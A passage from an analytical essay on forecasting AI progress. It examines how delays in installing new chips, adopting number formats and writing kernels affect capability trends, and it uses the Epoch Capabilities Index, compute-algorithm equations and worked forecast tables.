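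The later rows matter more here than the size of the 2012 jump. Error fell by about as much in 2014 and again in 2015 as it had in 2012. If AlexNet had used up the overhang in one step, progress would have slowed afterwards. Instead, progress in the contest sped up and stayed faster. The missing idea arrived suddenly, but researchers took several years to exploit it by building deeper networks and training them on more GPUs.

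### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The trend has one clear break, in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

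Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the break more formally. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four records, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The other three records were an index of mathematics tests, METR's estimates of the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. In three of the four records, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster.

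WeirdML showed no break. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and its record before reasoning models covers only about a year. The three records with a break draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models, so the acceleration may be weaker in other areas.

The break did not coincide with the release of a new chip. The H100 had been on sale for two years by September 2024, and Blackwell did not ship in volume until the end of that year. The initial jump was also modest: OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, against 130.0 for the previous leader, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the old rate.

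The change still drew on existing hardware. Reasoning models use far more computing power per answer, and developers already had plenty of H100s to supply it. They also began to spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from automatic scores. Moving existing chips to a use with better returns resembles a shrinking lag, which raises growth only while the lag is shrinking. If that explains the faster trend, the trend should slow once developers have moved as much computing power as they can, but it had not slowed two years later.

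For the period after the break, a line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's score makes it easier to see whether new chips affected scores.

| Record holder | Released | Score | Points above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | +2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | +1.0 |
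| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | +2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +1.5 |

All these scores lie within about two months' progress of the line. The record rose fastest from October 2025 to April 2026, gaining 11.4 points instead of the expected 7.6. OpenAI was then moving its training and its flagship model to Blackwell racks, so the extra four points are the best candidate for a jump caused by new hardware. They came over six months, which would fit smoothing. But part of the rise came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which trained on TPUs, and each score is uncertain by two or three points either way. The evidence for a Blackwell effect is therefore weak, and a large jump is unlikely.

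The results from autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. In September, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with a score of 166, about one point above the trend line. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, about seven points above the line, or half a year ahead of it. Epoch recalculates the index as results come in, and Astra's own score had risen to 169 by then, so a few of the seven points may come from a change of scale. The remaining gap is the largest departure from the line since the break. It will take a few more releases to tell whether this is a jump or a noisy score, and developers would have to say which chips they trained on before a jump could be linked to a chip.

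The clearest pause came earlier, during GPT-4's run at the top of the index, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a record. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, about 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus beat it nearly a year later, by 0.3 points. The record for models without reasoning then rose another six points in seven months.

This looks like bunching, and the dates fit a hardware explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s at the end of that chip's run, while developers were still receiving their H100s. A simpler explanation is that competitors needed about a year to catch up with OpenAI. Both could be true. The margin of error on GPT-4's score, from about 121 to 130, is too wide to measure the plateau well.

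A steady index is also weaker evidence for smoothing than it seems, because it averages many tests and takes the best model from several companies whose chips arrive at different times. Either step could hide sudden gains in particular skills or at particular companies.

### Which side is waiting

Progress can lag because developers lack software that exploits their hardware, or because they lack the hardware to do what they already know how to do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a shift from the first problem to the second in remarks quoted by Willison (2024). Around 2011, he recalled, better ideas seemed to be the main limit on AI, and he would not have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 changed that by showing that a larger model would do better at a wide range of practical tasks. He said that if he were offered the same computer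 today, he would use it and then ask for more.

The record of the early 2010s partly supports Karpathy. Coates and colleagues' largest network did worse than their smaller one. But AlexNet was too big for one GPU, so a GPU with more memory would have helped Krizhevsky immediately. Karpathy's recollection probably fits most researchers of the time better than it fits the few who were training large networks on GPUs.

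His test distinguishes the two situations well because it depends on what an extra machine would be worth to the people who would use it, and rents measure that in money. If developers had no good use for more computing power, the price of older chips should fall quickly when new ones arrive. H100 rents rose in 2026, and frontier developers needed a year or more to build up enough Blackwell racks. Both facts suggest that these developers are waiting for hardware.

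Gains can be bunched for one part of a chip and smooth for another. The sparse circuits on an H100 are mostly idle because the software for them never became convenient, so a good new method for using them could produce a sudden gain. The rest of the chip is in such demand that the H100's price is rising, so gains from that part should follow chip deliveries.

If deliveries slow, the lag will soften the effect. Newman cites the common expectation that by 2030 AI will use most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, after which computing power can't keep growing as fast. Memory could run short sooner, as one forecast puts AI's share of world production at 69% in 2027. If growth in hardware potential fell from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year while the average lag stayed at 1.5 years, the gap between potential and use would narrow from about 3.9 times to 1.8. Software would still be catching up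 with hardware already delivered, so growth in use would slow later than growth in supply, and a forecaster watching only capability would see the slowdown a year or two after it began.

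## How forecasts should model the lag

Capability scores would reveal such a slowdown late. To see it earlier, a forecaster has to track the inputs separately, and a simple identity lists them:

effective compute = chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency

The first four terms multiply to the number of operations in a training run. Algorithmic efficiency converts that number into the operations an older method would need for the same result. Suppose 10,000 B200s train for 90 days in 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. They perform 10,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If last year's methods needed three times as many operations for the same result, the run's effective compute is about 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

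### Where a lag can hide

| Term | What delays it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories, buildings and power | 16 months from Blackwell's volume shipments to OpenAI's flagship on racks |
| Peak throughput | Programs that still use longer numbers | 26 months before the first well-documented frontier run in 8 bits on the H100 |
| Utilisation | Kernels written for an older chip | Attention on the H100 rose from 35% to 75% of peak after almost two years |
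| Time | Crashes, and chips busy with other work | Developers rarely publish figures |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Ideas nobody has tried, or that pay off only in larger runs | AlexNet, about two years after the GTX 580 |

Even a disclosed operation count is hard to interpret, because peak throughput depends on the number format. The B200s in the example would perform only 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 16 bits over the same 90 days. Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that Rubin is 4.4 times faster in 8 bits than in 16, whereas older chips were only twice as fast. A forecaster who compares operation counts across chip generations therefore needs to know the format.

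The time term depends mostly on how a developer divides its chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. New chips can therefore greatly increase a company's research capacity without increasing the size of its largest run.

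### Faster kernels and the efficiency term

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by counting operations, which leaves out the gains from faster kernels. Such gains, which get more out of a given chip without changing what the program computes, are usually called software-for-hardware progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated efficiency from published image-recognition models, using the number of operations each needed in training. They left out later re-implementations of old models, partly because newer libraries such as cuDNN and cuBLAS might have helped those versions. They estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months (95% range: 4 to 25 months), a gain of about 2.5 times a year. That figure excludes the libraries' own contribution, so a forecaster who multiplies it by chip sales and peak speeds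 will miss the gains from years of kernel work.

The opposite error is to count kernels twice. Learning algorithms and data together give nanochat an estimated 40-fold saving over GPT-2, measured in operations. Tuning for the hardware raises the estimate to 100-fold, measured by cost on a fixed chip. Forecasters can use either figure, but the second already includes the rise in utilisation, so they must hold utilisation constant if they use it. Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency by training compute but offer training time as a simple stand-in, noting that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Faster kernels also cut training time, so the two definitions can give different answers.

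Gains from tuning software to hardware also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. The gain returns with each new chip, because engineers start from low utilisation, but it doesn't compound across generations. Forecasters should model it separately from the long-run trend in algorithms, using a term that rises and levels off, as the maturity curve for the MI355X does.

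The choice of test also matters. An earlier study by other researchers found that the compute later models needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that this kind of estimate can vary by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy target. Older models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant. They may be unable to reach a hard target at any realistic budget, and nearly all the progress is then attributed to algorithms.

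### Two equations for a training run

The simplest model of how hardware and software combine multiplies them. With C for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute,

C = A × T

Researchers often use this form to calculate A as C/T, which credits algorithms with any gain that compute doesn't explain. Appendix A of Cunningham and colleagues' paper sets an extreme alternative beside it:

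C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until T grows.

Suppose T is 100 and A is 10, in arbitrary units, and a compute freeze holds T constant while A triples every year.

| Years into the freeze | A | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
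| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 81,000 | 10,000 |

The two equations agree for two years, so steady progress early in a freeze would not show which one is right.

The two equations can also differ after a hardware step. If T jumps from 100 to 300 while A is 10, capability triples under both. If A is already 1,000, capability still triples under the first equation but rises ninefold under the second, from 10,000 to 90,000, because the extra compute also makes waiting ideas usable, as in the bunching case.

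The truth is probably between them. Gundlach and colleagues, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that algorithms improve about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. If a three-year freeze slowed progress to the small-scale rate, algorithms would improve 3.4-fold instead of 16-fold.

That may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their runs were growing. If compute stayed limited, they would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university labs already do to some extent.

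The size of the correction also depends on how companies measure progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead runs its 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

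Davidson concludes that companies probably measure progress often enough to keep this bias small. It does look small after one year in his example, but applying the two rates to a three-year freeze gives gains of 37-fold and 16-fold. For a freeze, forecasters would do better to use the efficiency of new algorithms at the old scale, which companies could publish without disclosing the algorithms.

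### Compute as an input to research

Both equations describe a single training run. A different kind of model describes the research that raises A. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, uses a standard formula from economics:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power for research, and L is research labour by people or AI. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ sets how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, unlimited labour raises the pace only to a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. The next table gives the pace relative to today's.

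| ρ | Ceiling with compute fixed | 100 times the labour | 100 times the labour, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (low substitution) | 2× | 2.0× | 3.9× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 6.0× | 9.7× |
| 0 (high substitution) | none | 10× | 14× |

If AI researchers substitute poorly for compute (ρ = −1), progress during a compute freeze can reach at most twice today's pace, however many researchers there are. New hardware then speeds progress more than it would if substitution were easier. Doubling the compute almost doubles the pace at ρ = −1 but raises it only 1.4-fold at ρ = 0. The date on which chips become usable therefore matters most if AI researchers are plentiful and cannot replace experiments.

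Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used −0.4 to argue against a software explosion, which implies a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace. Forethought argues that ρ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because a more efficient algorithm lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson notes that algorithms have kept improving even though the world has enough chips for fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs than it did a decade ago, because those runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This weakens the objection that only experiments near that size count.

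That reply is good evidence against a very low ρ. It is weaker evidence about ρ after a hundredfold increase in labour, because the studies behind the economists' estimates typically cover changes of about twofold. Davidson himself gave only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would rise by five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware.

### Two earlier forecasts

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, the AI researcher Andy Jones asked on LessWrong, "Are we in an AI overhang?" GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars to train, and companies such as Google could afford far more. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger within months.

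GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Google's PaLM used about eight times as many as GPT-3 in April 2022. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times as many as GPT-3, on a speculative estimate, and finished training in August 2022, 25 months after Jones's post. Jones was right that money was available but unspent, and he was close on the eventual size of the training run, but he expected it much too soon. The overhang was in budgets, and turning that money into a cluster took about two years. Nesov's 2025 timetable for Blackwell allowed for construction, and its low end was accurate to within about two months.

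Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, multiplied physical compute by software efficiency, as in the first equation. Its main result was a median of about three years between AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. This forecast is harder to score and remains open because nobody has agreed on a date for the first milestone.

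Capability has kept rising at companies whose training runs are not especially large, which supports the multiplicative link. However, the measured value of an algorithm depends on the size of the run, which counts against the link. Any forecast that uses the link and counts new chips at release will also place their contribution to frontier training about a year too early.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

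In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that most AI progress comes from software. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), responds to an OpenAI proposal that companies pace their work using pretraining loss, a model's error before reinforcement learning. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. A Chinese report on the article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

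xAI trained Grok 3 with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in early 2025, and later Claude models passed it with less compute. They could not have done so if the min(A, T) equation held strictly and algorithms had already caught up with compute. This is strong evidence that, for single training runs, either algorithms still had room to improve at that scale or the equation is too strict.

It is weaker evidence about compute in general, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Some of a small model's ability may also come from a larger model that produced its training data, and the small model's operation count would not include the larger model's compute. Nesov notes that the word "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

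Research compute can drive algorithmic progress even while training runs stay small. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The evaluation group METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute to supply its faster researchers, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to below 50%.

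The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a hardware lag slows software progress. If research compute grows 2.5-fold a year and arrives a year late, software progress slows by a factor of 2.5^0.45, or about 1.5, to two-thirds of the speed it could have reached. An accounting of training runs would still show only software gains. The exponents are guesses, so the factor could easily be 1.2 or 2.

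Kaplan's figures also show that estimates of "algorithmic progress" depend on whether it is measured by loss or by capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 133 to about 140. A measure based on loss would record almost no progress between them. Conversely, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling four to ten times faster in 2026 than before, without a matching acceleration in capability.

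A forecaster can accept both Kaplan's statement and the finding that algorithms depend on compute by using two compute terms. One is the size of the training run, which has mattered less recently. The other is research capacity, which sets the pace at which A improves. New hardware affects both, but the effect through research capacity takes longer because researchers have to run experiments first.

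### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer orders 100 chips of a new generation. Each runs existing programs twice as fast as the old chip, and four times as fast once those programs use a new number format. These figures are invented but close to those of recent generations. At full use, the order is worth 400 old chips.

Installed capacity is the best starting point for a forecast. If a developer installs its chips at an even rate between months 6 and 30, roughly in line with the slower estimates for Blackwell, a quarter of them are running after one year and three quarters after two.

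The new format also takes time to spread. A simple distributed lag for the share of work that uses it is

F(t) = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−t/T))

where t is the number of months since release, T is now the average lag in months, and q is the chance that nobody ever uses the format. The lags for 16-, 8- and 4-bit training were about 0, 26 and 9 months, so 12 months is a fair value for T. Of those three features and 2:4 sparsity, only sparsity failed to catch on, which suggests a q of 25%. Failures are easier to overlook than successes, so 30% seems safer. Capacity is the number of installed chips × (2 + 2F).

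| Assumptions | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, full use | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Chips count once installed | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| And the format spreads with an average lag of 12 months | 82 | 280 | 390 |
| And there is a 30% chance that nobody uses it | 72 | 241 | 333 |
| Same, but AI cuts the average lag to 6 months | 80 | 253 | 340 |
| Same as the fourth row, but installation takes 12 months instead of 24 | 144 | 321 | 333 |

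Installation matters most in the first year. The software lag matters less than expected because programmers work on the format while builders are still installing chips. By the third year, the largest remaining uncertainty is whether the format works at all. A forecast should report both possible capacities, about 390 and 200, because the developer will have one or the other and is unlikely to have the expected capacity of 333.

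Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). A doubling therefore adds 4.5 points, or four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If the developer keeps 100 old chips running, its total capacity after a year is 500 in the first forecast and 172 in the fourth. The difference amounts to about seven points, or six months of progress, if the developer puts all its capacity into one training run. Kaplan's figures suggest that developers often don't, so six months is probably an upper limit.

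An index that tracks the best model rises when the first laboratory succeeds, so a forecaster also has to assume how correlated the laboratories' timing is. With the same T and q, a single laboratory has a 44% chance of using the format within a year.

| How four laboratories are related | Chance that at least one uses the format within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together, at the same time | 44% | 61% |
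| The format works for all or none, but their delays are independent | 69% | 70% |
| Everything is independent | 90% | 98% |

The middle row seems the most realistic. Whether a format preserves accuracy depends mostly on the format itself, so if one laboratory fails with it, others are more likely to fail too. Timing varies more between laboratories. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up may reflect the same switch to reasoning models, made later. Shared NVIDIA libraries would bring laboratories' dates closer together, while Google's separate chips would spread them out.

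Forecasts should model AI that writes kernels as a reduction in T, the average lag. If hardware potential grows 2.5-fold a year, cutting the lag from 12 months to 6 gives a one-time gain of 1.6-fold. If the lag kept halving with every two-year chip generation, successive gains would be 1.6-, 1.3- and 1.1-fold, and their product could never exceed 2.5. Annual growth would be about 3.1-fold for the first two years, 2.8-fold for the next two, and then close to 2.5-fold again.

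Lasting acceleration would have to come from AI improving algorithms, which have no such limit. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate 9% per point since early 2025, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff that probably overstates the gain, but they expect the figure to rise. They also cite an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small model. The agents found cheap improvements first, and their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run.

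### A test on past chips

Forecasters can test these choices by forecasting from each chip's release date, using only what was known then. They could first predict the time between a chip's release and its first well-documented top-ten model, then compare their predictions with the latest estimate for each NVIDIA chip, starting with the V100's 21 months.

| Chip | Actual gap | Assuming immediate use | Average of earlier chips | Same as previous chip |
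|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 17 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| H100 | 13 | 0 | 19 | 17 |
| Blackwell | 12 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| Average error (months) | – | 14 | 5 | 3 |

Using the historical average gap predicts far better than assuming immediate use. Using the previous chip's gap works better still because the gaps have been shrinking, although three predictions are too few to show whether that will continue. Part of the shrinkage may also come from developers and suppliers announcing their chips sooner. In the same test on the date of each chip's largest run, the historical average is off by about four months on average.

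A harder test is whether hardware dates improve forecasts of capability. A forecaster could rerun Epoch AI's comparison of curves, adding a distributed-lag term for each company's installed chips, and check whether the result predicts the following six months better than a straight line. This requires separate records for each company.

The test must also allow for some uncertainty in dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* placed the 2024 acceleration in April, while a later analysis of the same index placed it in September. Since then, record scores up to June 2026 have stayed within about 2.5 points of a straight line. If the index rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, a hardware step that multiplied effective compute by less than about 1.5 would be too small to detect against that variation.
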